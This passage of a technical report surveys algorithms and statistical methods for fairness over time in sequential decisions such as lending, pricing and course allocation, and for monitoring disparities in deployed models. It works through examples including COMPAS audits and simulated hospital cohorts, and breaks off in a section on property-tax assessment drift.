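A lender can satisfy fairness in hindsight by starting with small loans. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, Cautious Fair Exploration, first gives everyone the same small loan $\varepsilon$ while it compares a finite list of candidate models of repayment. It stops exploring once the data make one model at least $T$ times as likely as each of the others. It then uses the best individually fair policy for that model, with $\varepsilon$ as the minimum loan, so no one gets less than a similar person got before.

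The choice of $\varepsilon$ is a compromise. A tiny loan may reveal little about who defaults, but a large one commits the lender to lending at least that much to bad risks forever. If the information from each decision shrinks like $\varepsilon^M$ as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the best choice is $\varepsilon = T^{-1/(M+1)}$, and regret grows at most like

$$T^{M/(M+1)} \log T$$

With $M=0$, this is only $\log T$. Gupta and Kamble also construct cases in which no method that is fair in hindsight can achieve a lower power of $T$. In those cases, a lender not bound by the rule could keep its total regret below a constant, however many decisions it made.

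Suppose a lender expects 10,000 indistinguishable applicants, and its decision is the probability of approving a loan of fixed size. It knows that either 75% of them would repay (the good case) or 25% would (the bad case), and that a default costs as much as a repaid loan earns. It learns only from the loans it grants, so $M=1$ and $\varepsilon$ is 1%. Each repayment makes the good case three times as likely relative to the bad one, and each default does the reverse. The lender needs a ratio of 10,000, which takes 18 loans on average, or about 1,800 applicants at a 1% approval rate. In the good case, it has by then rejected nearly all of these applicants and can start approving everyone, while in the bad case it must keep approving 1%. Without the rule, it could have approved everyone until it had about 18 outcomes, then stopped if the results were bad.

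This caution disadvantages whoever applies first. Gupta and Kamble acknowledge that the first people to apply for a new kind of loan may be those in the greatest financial need, and that such need may be more common in some groups. Suppose groups A and B each supply 5,000 of the 10,000 applicants in the good case, but three quarters of the first 1,800 come from group B. The lender then approves about 91% of group A and 73% of group B. The cumulative gap is 18 percentage points, even though the lender treated every applicant at least as well as everyone before them.

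Two further conditions limit the rule's use in lending. First, the lender must know in advance roughly how many decisions it will make, because Gupta and Kamble prove that no single method does well over both a short and a long period. Second, the lending environment must not change. If a plant closes and fewer people can repay, the lender cannot tighten its terms under the rule, and the regret results no longer apply.

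### Prices that may only fall

*Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (Salem, Gupta and Kamble, 2021) extends the idea from individuals to groups and to other comparisons. Given any rule that compares what different people or groups receive, a sequence of decisions is fair at the time of decision if each recipient passes that comparison against everything others have received by the time the decision is made.

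In their pricing example, a shop charges young people no more than adults and charges adults at most $5 more than young people. If $p_{i,t}$ is the price for group $i$ at time $t$, and $s(i,j)$ is the extra amount that group $i$ may pay compared with group $j$, fairness at the time of decision requires

$$p_{i,t} \le p_{j,t'} + s(i,j) \quad \text{for all } t' \le t$$

The allowance within a group is zero, so the shop can never raise any group's price. Cutting one group's price can also force a cut for the other. Suppose the shop charges young people $20 and adults $24. If it cuts the youth price to $15, it must immediately cut the adult price to $20 or less.

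The shop doesn't know which prices earn the most, so it has to experiment, but ordinary methods of experimenting raise prices as well as lower them. Salem and colleagues instead start at the highest price and work down. Their method tries two nearby prices, uses them to estimate how revenue changes with price, and calculates the next cut from the higher of the two. This makes the cut smaller, so the price is unlikely to fall below the best one. If it did, the shop could not raise it again.

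For two groups, regret grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, which is the best possible rate even for a shop that may raise prices. For more groups, Salem and colleagues prove a rate of about $T^{2/3}$ and conjecture that $\sqrt T$ is achievable. Over a million sales, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000, ignoring constant factors. The results assume that revenue is a smooth curve with a well-rounded peak. If the shop knows only that revenue has a single peak and does not jump, the ban on raising prices worsens the best rate from about $T^{2/3}$ to $T^{3/4}$, according to two other studies that Salem and colleagues cite.

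Salem and colleagues point to a lawsuit in which customers accused Amazon of raising the prices of essential goods by more than 450% during the pandemic. A ban on price increases would prevent such rises, but it would also stop a shop from passing on a higher wholesale price, unless the shop built costs into the comparison. Salem and colleagues suggest relaxing the limit over time, so that a price from last year would restrict the shop less than one from yesterday.

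### Limiting the comparison to recent decisions

Heidari and Krause (2018), in *Preventing Disparate Treatment in Sequential Decision Making*, had already proposed a version with a time limit. They compare only people who arrive within $K$ steps of each other (here $K$ is a number of decisions), and they add a tolerance $\gamma$:

$$|y_t - y_s| \le d(x_t,x_s) + \gamma \quad \text{whenever } |t-s| \le K$$

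$y_t$ is the score or prediction that the system assigns to a person with features $x_t$. For yes-or-no decisions, $y_t$ is the probability of a yes, so two identical applicants can get different answers by chance.

Heidari and Krause use a simple case to show why $K$ cannot be infinite. Suppose everyone is identical and the first prediction is 0 when the truth is 1. If $K$ were infinite, every later prediction would have to stay at or below $\gamma$, even after the error became clear. A finite $K$ lets the learner correct the error gradually. With $K=100$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the next 100 people can get 0.1, the following 100 can get 0.2, and the prediction can reach 1 after about 900 people.

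Their algorithm works alongside any ordinary learning method. For each new person, it takes the learner's prediction and calculates the range of values consistent with the last $K$ decisions, which always exists. If the prediction lies outside that range, the algorithm moves it to the nearest end. Once the learner has enough data to find a good model, the algorithm needs at most $K/\gamma$ further cases (1,000 in this example) before it can follow that model exactly. The proof assumes that the data come from an unchanging distribution and that the final model treats similar people similarly.

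Heidari and Krause also tested the algorithm on a task where the second assumption fails, predicting violent crime rates for 1,994 US communities one after another. An unrestricted learner satisfied the rule, even for neighbouring cases, only when the tolerance was above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their algorithm's error grew as the window lengthened, and grew faster when the tolerance was smaller, but they judge the error comparable to the unrestricted learner's. The data describe communities rather than people applying in order, so the test shows little about how a window would work in lending.

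A lender whose applicants change has a reason to prefer this rule to fairness in hindsight, because the rule lets it tighten its terms as well as relax them, in small steps. However, Gupta and Kamble reject the related idea of treating similar people more differently as more time passes. They argue that a lender could then treat someone from group A generously and later turn away a similar person from group B, justified only by the passage of time. The same objection applies to a time limit of any length, because it concerns whether the date of an application is a legitimate reason for different treatment.

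### Why the present situation is not enough

In sequential decisions, a quantity is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, such as today's loan applicants and their credit scores. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen et al., 2024) argues that fairness is often non-Markovian. Even if a lender has the same applicants with the same credit scores on two different days, whether it is fair to approve one of them may depend on who received earlier loans.

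Dividing 80,000 doses of vaccine between two countries over four months illustrates why timing matters. Under one plan, country A gets 20,000 doses in each of the first two months and country B gets the same in each of the next two. Under the other, each country gets 10,000 doses a month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, country A is ahead by 20,000 doses after one month, 40,000 after two and 20,000 after three.

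Alamdari and colleagues separate the choices involved. A status function records how each person or group has fared so far, for example how many doses it has received. An aggregation function turns these figures into a fairness score. The evaluator must also choose when to apply it:

- Long-term fairness uses only the end of the process, so the two vaccine plans score the same.
- Periodic fairness uses regular intervals, such as every month.
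- Anytime fairness uses every step.
- Bounded fairness uses moments defined by an event, such as the delivery of each further million doses.

An evaluator also has to combine the periodic scores. Averaging the size of the monthly gap gives 20,000 for the first plan and zero for the second. Counting only the worst month gives 40,000 and zero.

A standard reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and reward, chooses its actions from the current state, so it cannot learn to take turns if the state doesn't show whose turn it is. Adding a memory to the state, such as a running count of loans to each group, solves this problem. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory is enough exactly when the status function has finitely many possible values and a machine with finitely many states can compute its value. A loan count that can grow forever doesn't meet these conditions, but real processes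 and simulations usually end before this matters.

The memory also lets the algorithm learn more from each decision. Suppose the lender approves someone from group A when that group is three loans ahead. The change in the applicant's credit score does not depend on the count, so the algorithm can calculate what the reward would have been if group A had been two loans behind, and learn from that imaginary case too. Alamdari and colleagues call this method FairQCM.

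They tested it in a simulated bank with four customers, two in each group. At the start, customers in group A repay with probability 0.5 and those in group B with probability 0.9. Each customer applies with probability 0.9 in each of 40 rounds, and the bank grants one loan per round. A repayment raises that customer's repayment probability by 0.1 and a default lowers it by 0.1, within limits of 0.2 and 0.9. The bank must make a profit of 10%, and in every round it loses points equal to the difference between the two groups' loan totals so far. Over the 40 rounds, the bank would lose 20 points if it alternated strictly between the groups, and 820 if it gave every loan to one group.

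FairQCM added up to ten imaginary cases per round. Over ten runs of 1,000 simulated episodes each, it achieved better fairness scores than both a neural network with its own learned memory and methods that stored loan counts without imaginary cases. All the methods reached the profit target. This supports the claim that memory and imaginary cases help a learner share loans between groups, at least in a bank with four customers. However, the score counts loans per group, not per person, so the bank could give one customer in group A twenty loans and the other none and get the same score as if each had received ten.

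### Putting history into the objective

Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems*, treat history as something to weigh against other goals. Their decision-maker chooses the allocation $x$ that maximises

$$Q(x) + \beta F_H(x)$$

where $Q$ measures quality, $F_H$ measures fairness over the past allocations $H$ together with the new one, and $\beta$ sets how much fairness matters.

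Their running example is a university department that divides courses between two lecturers. Over the past four semesters, the first taught 2, 1.5, 3 and 2 courses and the second taught 1, 1.5, 0 and 1, for totals of 8.5 and 3.5. The fairness score is 1 minus the difference between the two totals divided by their sum. The department now has three courses to assign. If it splits them equally, the totals become 10 and 5, and the score is 1 − 5/15 = 0.67. If the second lecturer takes all three, the totals become 8.5 and 6.5, and the score is 0.87.

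Torres and colleagues also allow older semesters to count for less, as in a decayed gap, with a discount factor $\gamma$ per semester. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first lecturer's past load counts as 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 1.5 × 0.125 + 2 × 0.0625 = 2.06 courses, and the second's counts as 0.75. The difference shrinks from 5 courses to 1.31, which changes the best allocation:

| Courses for the first and second lecturer | Score for this semester only | Score with full history | Score with history discounted by half |
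|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.5 | **1.00** | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 | **0.95** |
| 0.5 and 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 0 and 3 | 0.00 | **0.87** | 0.71 |

The second lecturer should teach all three courses if there is no discounting. With discounting, that would overcorrect, and the best split is one course for the first lecturer and two for the second.

Planning ahead can change the best allocation again. If the department knows that the first lecturer will be unable to teach next semester, the best plan with full history assigns the two lecturers 0.5 and 2.5 courses now, then 0 and 3 next semester. Both lecturers then finish with nine courses. A department that planned one semester at a time would assign 0 and 3 courses in both semesters, and the lecturers would finish with 8.5 and 9.5.

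Lowering the discount factor raises the score sooner without compensating for past unfairness, although Torres and colleagues misleadingly describe it as a faster way to compensate. They calculate that if the department splits the courses equally from now on, the score reaches 0.99 after 26 semesters with $\gamma=0.9$ and after two with $\gamma=0.25$. In both cases, the first lecturer has still taught five more courses than the second. The score rises because the formula gives that difference less weight each semester.

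The case for forgetting past decisions rests partly on how people feel about them. *Grace Period is All You Need* (2024) reports a survey that asked respondents to imagine learning that another customer had received a 10% discount, either five minutes ago or a month ago. The most common answer, chosen by 46.4%, was that the recent discount seemed more unfair. This is some evidence about irritation over prices, but little evidence that a refused mortgage matters less after a few years.

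Making up for past imbalances can increase the total burden a lot or very little. In one test by Torres and colleagues, four vehicles had to visit 12 locations, and one had driven 203 units in the past while another had driven 37. The shortest set of routes totalled 74 units. Routes that were fair for that day alone totalled 112, and routes that made up for the past totalled 151, about twice the minimum. In another test with 40 workers, taking history into account cut the average burden on the four most burdened workers from 98 to 51. The average for everyone else rose from 68 to 74, and the total burden increased by less than 2%.

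### Does an earlier disadvantage call for compensation now?

In these tests, the lecturer, vehicle or worker that gets relief is the same one that carried the burden. Few people would object to giving an overworked lecturer a lighter semester. But a lender mostly meets new applicants, so if it makes up for past decisions by favouring a group, it may benefit people who were not harmed by those decisions.

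The table of 200 decisions at the start of this report shows how hard it is to match the two. The lender approved 80% of the creditworthy people in group A and 70% of those in group B. Approving four more creditworthy people in group B would have closed the gap. But the lender turned away twelve creditworthy people in each group. Nobody can say which four of the twelve in group B the disparity harmed, and the twelve in group A each lost just as much. If the lender owes something to the people it wrongly rejected, it owes it to all 24, half of whom are in group A. Four extra approvals this year would be enough if it instead owes something to group B as a whole, though they would probably go to people who had never applied before.

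The objection to the second approach is that a loan to a newcomer does not help the person who was refused. If the lender has a fixed amount to lend, someone in group A who had no part in the earlier decisions also loses a loan. Compensation by group can also conflict with individual fairness. Unless the agreed distance counts group membership as a relevant difference, fairness in hindsight requires a lender that offers group B easier terms to offer them to similar people in group A who apply later, so the compensation becomes a general easing of terms. Heidari and Krause note that in US employment law, people usually try to prove unequal treatment by pointing to similar people whom the employer treated better, and compensation by group creates such comparisons.

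Supporters of compensation can reply that refusals also harm people other than those refused. A rejected business loan can leave a family without savings and a neighbourhood with fewer jobs, so a newcomer from the same group may well be affected by earlier refusals. They can add that a lender required to be fair only from now on keeps whatever it gained by discriminating. Public policy has sometimes accepted this reasoning. Salem and colleagues describe affirmative action as a constraint over time, in which an organisation's past decisions limit its present ones.

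Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the same people come back and whether today's applicants still bear the effects of earlier decisions, which none of these formulas include. The argument for compensation is strong when the same people return, and the lender can then keep a record for each person. If the applicants are new, a difference in past totals does not by itself justify favouring them, and someone has to show that the harm persists.

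The lender could try to compensate the rejected applicants directly by reopening their files, but it doesn't know which of them would have repaid. In the table, it rejected 60 people in group B, 48 of whom would have defaulted. Approving all 60 would give loans to the 12 it wrongly refused, but also to the 48 who could not repay.

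## How surely can fairness be estimated from a single run of decisions?

Whichever score the lender chooses, it can compute that score from only one history of decisions. The same model would have produced a somewhat different history with other applicants. A fairness monitor therefore processes the decisions as the lender makes them and reports an interval for the disparity. The interval's width depends on how often someone checks it and on what the lender assumes about change over time.

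### What the record shows and what it hides

Cano and colleagues reduce the problem to coin tosses. Each decision about an applicant from group B is a toss, and heads is an approval. The coin's bias $p_i$ is the probability that the model in use at that moment approves someone from the group. (For a model with fixed rules, this is the share of the group's possible applicants that it would approve.) Retraining the model may replace the coin. If $x_i$ is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection, there are three quantities to monitor after $t$ decisions:

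$$\text{outcome fairness}=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}x_i, \qquad \text{bias fairness}=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}p_i, \qquad \text{current fairness}=p_t$$

Suppose the lender's first model approves applicants from group B with probability 0.6. After 500 of these applicants, the lender retrains the model and the probability falls to 0.4. The lender approves 305 of the first 500 applicants and 190 of the next 500. After all 1,000, outcome fairness is 0.495, bias fairness is 0.5 and current fairness is 0.4. The next applicant should care about current fairness, though someone turned away last year may care about outcome fairness.

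The lender can calculate outcome fairness exactly by keeping a running average, because it observes every outcome. It never observes the probabilities, so it has to estimate the other two fairness measures.

Cano and colleagues show that, without assumptions about how the process changes, no monitor can estimate the long-run value of even outcome fairness. To see why, suppose the lender has rejected all of the first 10,000 applicants from group B. The group's long-run approval rate will be 0 if the lender keeps rejecting everyone, but 1 if it approves everyone from the next applicant onwards. The record so far is the same in both cases, and a longer record would not help, because the switch could always come later.

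### Looking once and looking every day

The simplest assumption is that the approval probability never changes. The monitor then reports the observed rate plus or minus an error bound. If $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05, Cano and colleagues give two bounds:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{single}}=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2t}}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{all}}=\sqrt{\frac{1.1\left(2\log\left(\pi\log(t)/\sqrt6\right)+\log(2/\delta)\right)}{t}}$$

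After 1,000 decisions, the single-time bound is 4.3 percentage points and the all-times bound is 9.4. If the lender has approved half of these applicants, the intervals are 45.7% to 54.3% and 40.6% to 59.4%.

At any one moment chosen in advance, the narrower interval contains the true rate with a probability of at least 95%. For the wider interval, there is a probability of at least 95% that every interval the monitor ever reports contains the true rate. An auditor who plans a single review after 1,000 decisions can use the narrower interval, but one who checks every month and intends to act as soon as something seems wrong needs the wider one, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true rate.

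With the textbook 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors), the chance of missing the true value at least once is about 19% over ten equally spaced looks and about 32% over fifty. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* that an interval designed for a single look is certain to miss eventually if the looks never end, because an average's random swings shrink slightly more slowly than the interval does. At 95% confidence, their proof applies only after about $10^{17}$ decisions, so in practice the danger is in the first few dozen looks.

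One way to build an all-times bound is to divide the 5% chance of error among the looks. Look number $t$ gets a share of $6/(\pi^2t^2)$, and these shares add up to 1 over infinitely many looks. This allows a 3% chance of error at the first look and 0.03% at the tenth. After 1,000 decisions, this method gives a bound of 9.5 points, about the same as the formula above. Over longer periods the formula gives a tighter bound. After 100,000 decisions, the formula gives 1.0 point and this method gives 1.2.

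Only part of the difference between 4.3 and 9.4 points comes from repeated looks. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, whose 2021 theorem underlies the formula, give a tighter version that lowers the bound to about 6.5 points for yes-or-no decisions. The single-time bound is also cautious, because it holds for every possible approval rate. The textbook interval for a rate near 50% is only 3.1 points either way.

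If the lender retrains its model during the period, the interval remains valid for bias fairness. The differences $x_i-p_i$ still average out towards zero no matter how the lender picks the next probability, and the same kind of inequality covers them. But the interval is no longer valid for current fairness. In the example with the retrained model, the single-time interval runs from 45.2% to 53.8%, which contains the average probability of 50% but not the 40% that the next applicant faces.

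### From one rate to a gap

To estimate the demographic parity gap between two groups, Henzinger and colleagues pair the first applicant from group A with the first from group B, the second with the second, and so on. The difference between the two decisions in each pair is 1, 0 or −1, and the average difference is the estimate. Because the differences span a range of 2 instead of 1, and each one uses two decisions, the bounds are much wider. The table gives the bounds in percentage points at 95% confidence, with the decisions used to estimate the gap split equally between the groups.

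| Decisions | One group's rate, single time | One group's rate, all times | Gap, single time | Gap, all times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 12.1 | 26.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 |

A lender watching continuously for a 5-point gap would need more than 30,000 decisions before the all-times bound became that narrow. Pairing also discards data when the groups differ in size. For example, 900 applicants from group A and 100 from group B make only 100 pairs.

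Pairing is useful because it extends to more complicated comparisons, but for a plain difference between two fixed rates there is a tighter single-time bound. Applying the same inequality directly to the two averages gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_a}+\frac{1}{n_b}\right)}$$

This is 8.6 points instead of 12.1 with 500 applicants from each group, and 14.3 points instead of 27.2 with 900 from one group and 100 from the other.

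In the table of 200 decisions at the start of this report, the demographic parity gap was 16 points. With 100 applicants from each group, the direct bound gives a margin of 19 points either side, so its interval includes zero. The textbook interval, about 2 to 30 points, excludes zero. It is narrower because it relies on an approximation and on the observed rates, while the direct bound makes no such approximation and allows for the worst case. Neither method rules out a true equal opportunity gap of zero, because the observed 10-point gap is based on only 60 creditworthy people in one group and 40 in the other.

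An audit that finds nothing may therefore just have had too few people. The simulated hospital data in *KAISEN* show how misleading this can be. Gaps between racial groups averaged 27 points but were statistically significant for only 11 of 16 diseases, while gaps by food security averaged 18.5 points and were significant for all 16. The smallest racial group contained about nine patients who had the disease, and the smaller food-security group had 123. *KAISEN* recommends reporting, next to each gap, the smallest gap that the audit would probably have found:

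$$\text{minimum detectable gap}=(1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people with a positive outcome in the smallest group, $p$ is a reference rate that *KAISEN* sets at 0.30, and the two constants correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detection. For the 40 creditworthy people in group B, the formula gives 29 points. An audit of that table could easily have missed a gap of 20 points, and its author should report this limitation.

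### What further assumptions buy

If the approval probability is fixed, the monitor can also project the approval rate forward. If the single-time bound after 1,000 decisions is 4.3 points, the expected approval rate over the first 2,000 decisions is within about 2.1 points of the rate so far, because half of those outcomes are already known.

A weaker assumption is that the process is a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next event depends only on the current state. In the version by Henzinger and colleagues, the state includes the applicant's group and credit score, and the monitor observes both. Successive decisions may depend on one another, but the monitor can sort them by state. Suppose a process passes through states 1, 2, 1, 1, 2 and 3. Three steps start in state 1, and they lead to states 2, 1 and 2. To estimate the probability of moving from state 1 to state 2, the monitor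 records 1 for each step that leads to state 2 and 0 for the other, then treats the results 1, 0, 1 as independent tosses of one coin. In the same way, it can compare the approval rates of people in groups A and B who have the same credit score. This method requires that the approval probability for each state stay fixed and that every state keep recurring.

Estimation becomes far harder when the monitor cannot observe the state. Cano and colleagues describe two coins that land heads with probability 0.9 and 0.1, and a process that uses the same coin for a long time before it switches. A lender might similarly approve 90% of group B when credit is easy and 10% when it is tight, with a long-run average of 50%. If the chance of a switch at each decision is 1 in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that the lender will not switch in its first 1,000 decisions. If it starts when credit is easy, a monitor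 that assumes a fixed rate will then report about 90%, plus or minus 4.3 points. That estimate matches the current approval rate but is about 40 points above the long-run average. Cano and colleagues call such results premature verdicts.

To avoid them, the monitor needs an upper limit on the mixing time $\tau$, roughly the number of steps after which the starting state no longer matters. For a simple approval rate, the single-time bound becomes

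$$\sqrt{\frac{9\,\tau\log(2/\delta)}{2t}}$$

which is $3\sqrt\tau$ times the bound for a fixed rate. For the lender with two phases, the mixing time is about 3,500 decisions under the usual definition. Estimating its long-run approval rate to within 10 points takes nearly 6 million decisions, compared with 185 for a fixed rate. The lender must also know $\tau$ from somewhere else, since a record that contains no switch says little about how rare switches are. The theory further assumes that the process has already settled into its long-run pattern, which is a poor description of a newly launched model.

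For some processes, different runs never settle into a common pattern. Henzinger and colleagues consider someone who picks at random between two coins biased in opposite directions and tosses the chosen coin forever. Heads and tails are equally likely before the choice, so the design is fair on average, but every sequence is heavily biased in one direction. They therefore now define fairness by the limit of the sequence that actually occurs. This definition makes more sense for a lender that chose between two biased models at random, because only one of the models ever assesses its applicants.

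A monitor can track a changing quantity if it is given the size of each change. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) apply this in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* to the difference between two groups' average credit scores. If a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, each repayment in a group of 1,000 people raises the group's average by 0.001 and each default lowers it by the same amount. The monitor isn't given the initial average, but it can estimate it by subtracting the accumulated change from each score it observes and averaging the results. It then adds the accumulated change back to get the current average. After 300 repayments and 100 defaults, it would report its estimate of the initial average plus 0.2.

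This method makes no assumption about the lender's policy or who repays, but it depends heavily on the rule for how scores change. If a default actually lowers a score by five points, the group's average has fallen by 0.2 instead of rising by 0.2, and the reported interval does not reflect this error. Other lenders' decisions also affect credit scores, so a single bank would rarely know the full change.

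### Uncertainty in a model that is still learning

The lender may also want to know how certain the model's coefficients are, for example to judge whether a fairness penalty has reduced the weight of an applicant's postcode. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, calculate confidence intervals for the coefficients of a model that learns from a stream under such a penalty. The penalty grows as the groups' average scores move apart. Its exact form depends on how the applicants' features vary with group membership, which the lender has to estimate from the same applicants it uses to train the model.

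Each applicant therefore affects the model repeatedly, first through their own case and then through every later estimate of the penalty. Since an applicant counts for $1/n$ of the $n$th estimate, the first of 1,000 applicants has a total weight of about 7.5 across the estimates, and the 500th about 0.7. Standard formulas omit this source of error because they treat the penalty as known, so their intervals can be too wide or too narrow. Shi and colleagues add the missing terms and update them without storing past cases. They prove that the corrected intervals reach the intended coverage as the stream grows, if applicants are drawn independently from an unchanging population.

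The lender still needs to monitor its decisions, because these intervals describe coefficients and a penalty on average scores does not guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score of at least zero. In group A, 90% of people score 0.1 and the rest score −0.9. In group B, 90% score −0.1 and the rest score 0.9. Both groups average zero, but the lender approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

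### Betting against fairness

An auditor who mainly wants to know whether there is any gap can use a sequential test based on betting. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues developed one in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023). The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that the lender approves both groups at the same rate. Let $a_t$ and $b_t$ be the decisions about the next applicants from groups A and B, with 1 for an approval. Before seeing them, the auditor chooses a stake $\lambda_t$ between −1 and 1. The capital then changes to

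$$K_t=K_{t-1}\bigl(1+\lambda_t(a_t-b_t)\bigr)$$

With a stake of 0.2, the capital grows by 20% if the lender approves only the applicant from group A, shrinks by 20% if it approves only the applicant from group B, and stays the same if it approves both or rejects both. The auditor declares a gap when the capital reaches $20.

If there is no gap, every bet is fair, and the expected capital never rises above a dollar. Ville's inequality then implies that the capital has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. This limit holds even if the auditor checks after every pair and stops at any time. It also holds if the approval rates drift, as long as they remain equal between the groups.

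The choice of stake affects only how soon the auditor finds a gap. Suppose the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B. The capital reaches $20 after about 80 pairs on average with the best possible stake, 0.38, and after about 100 with a fixed stake of 0.2. The all-times interval for the gap would need about 890 pairs to exclude zero, partly because it allows for more variation than these decisions contain. Auditors don't know the best stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues adjust it after each pair in the direction that would have earned more, in steps that shrink as evidence accumulates. They prove that the expected time to detection grows as one over the square of the gap, apart from a logarithmic factor. When approval rates are near 50%, a gap of 5 points takes at least about 1,200 pairs to detect, and a gap of 2 points about 7,500.

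The test is slower to detect a gap that opens late. If the lender approves half of each group for the first 500 pairs, a fixed stake of 0.2 typically reduces the dollar to less than a cent. When the 20-point gap appears, the auditor needs about 270 pairs to reach $20 instead of 100. An adaptive stake would lose less during the fair period, but the stake would have to grow again after the gap appeared.

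### Alarms that add up small excesses

The cumulative sum (CUSUM) described earlier avoids this problem because it cannot fall below zero, so a long fair period leaves no deficit for later unfairness to make up. But chance will eventually set off a false alarm. Users judge a CUSUM by how long it runs between false alarms and how quickly it responds to a real change.

*KAISEN* measured both on simulated patients, using three random cohorts for each of 16 diseases, for a total of 48 runs of 40 windows each. At window 20, the simulation lowered the risk scores of sick patients who were on Medicaid or uninsured, so the model missed more of them. The alarm limit was a multiple of the gap's standard deviation during the eight baseline windows.

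| Limit, in standard deviations | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected, in windows | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 | 59 | 11 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 | 27 | 5 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 | 11 | 3 |

At the middle setting, the model scored about 3,000 patients between the change and the alarm. Raising the limit removed most false alarms but modestly increased missed and late detections. These results are averages over cohorts that differed sharply. At the middle setting, all 27 false alarms came from runs with one random seed, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from runs with another. The cohort with most of the missed shifts had the noisiest baseline, so it was given the highest limit even though the change was hardest to see there.

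Eight baseline windows are probably too few. The gap varied by about 5 points between windows, so the average of eight windows is typically off by nearly 2 points. If the baseline average is 2 points too low, the sum rises by about 0.015 per window even when nothing has changed. Over the 12 windows before the simulated shift, this adds 0.18, more than half of the typical limit of 0.31. The cohort with the false alarms did have a lower and more variable baseline average than the quietest one. A hospital could reduce this error by observing more windows before switching on the alarm, provided its patients did not change in the meantime.

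Narla applied a CUSUM to models already corrected for fairness with a Fairlearn method that gives each group its own decision thresholds. The study covered 21 pairs of a model and a domain such as criminal justice, lending, healthcare or education. For each pair, Narla simulated a relapse in which the demographic parity gap moved 60% of the way back to its uncorrected level. The alarm used the fixed limit of 0.1 and the slack of 0.01 described earlier.

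The monitor flagged nine pairs within two steps of deployment because the correction had never brought their gap below 0.1. It flagged another five pairs seven or eight steps into the simulated relapse, and never flagged the other seven. For one of these seven, a model that predicts school results, the gap rose from 0.01 to about 0.13 in the relapse, but the excess did not last long enough to trigger the alarm.

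The nine early alarms are the most useful result, because they show that a monitor should run from the day of deployment and compare the gap with a fixed standard. Some of these alarms depended on very few people, though. The monitor measured the gap between the most and least favoured groups, whatever their size. The test data for COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla recalculated the gaps using only groups of at least 30 people, two of the three income models had gaps of 0.114 and 0.078 after the correction. Under the alarm rule, the first would have taken more than 25 steps to set off an alarm, and the second would have set one off only after a relapse.

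The five later alarms are weaker evidence than they seem because all come from models trained on the same law school records. Narla also fixed the size of each relapse in advance, so the results show how the alarm responds to a given change but not how often such changes happen.

### Writing a monitor for a live stream

In a real system, the facts about one person arrive at different times, mixed with facts about everybody else. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) handles this with RTLola, a language for describing calculations on streams of timed events. People have also used RTLola to monitor unmanned aircraft and computer networks.

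When a court uses COMPAS, one event might record that the tool rated person 1, from group B, as low risk, and a later event that person 1 has reoffended. An RTLola specification first names the incoming streams, such as the event type, the person's number, the group and the risk rating. It then defines a stream that the monitor copies for each new person, so that each copy can track that person's later events and measure the delay. Further streams count the results by group, and a trigger sends a warning when the difference between the groups' rates exceeds a chosen limit. The monitor updates these figures as events arrive, and Baumeister and colleagues found it much faster than repeated database queries. The monitor only sends warnings, while a fairness shield also overrides decisions.

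The method turns one long history into many trials by treating each person's case as independent of the others. This assumption is reasonable for defendants whom a court assesses separately, but less so for applicants competing for a fixed number of jobs, because each hire lowers the other applicants' chances.

Baumeister and colleagues replayed COMPAS ratings from Broward County, Florida, where a later investigation by the news organisation ProPublica had found that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. Their monitor raised an alarm early in the replay, so a court with such a monitor could have learned of the disparity while still using the tool. There would still have been a delay, because a high-risk rating counts as wrong only after the person has gone the whole follow-up period without reoffending.

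## How much do disparities change after a model is deployed?

The best evidence comes from two studies of real records spanning many years, one on property tax around Chicago and one on surgery in US veterans' hospitals. Most other studies split an existing data set by date or add artificial changes to it. The clinical article *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (2022) defined fairness drift as performance that changes over time in different ways for different groups.

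### Systems that nobody changed

Owners pay property tax in proportion to the county assessor's valuation of their home. Suppose the assessor values a $100,000 home at $120,000 and a $400,000 home at $400,000. The first owner pays tax on 120% of the home's market value and the second on 100%. The assessor then keeps both valuations for three years, while the cheaper home's price rises to $150,000 and the more expensive home's to $500,000. Both owners now pay tax on 80% of market value, so the disparity has disappeared. If the cheaper home's price then rose to $200,000 and the other home's price stayed the same, the cheaper home's owner would pay tax on only 60% of market value, and the disparity would be reversed.

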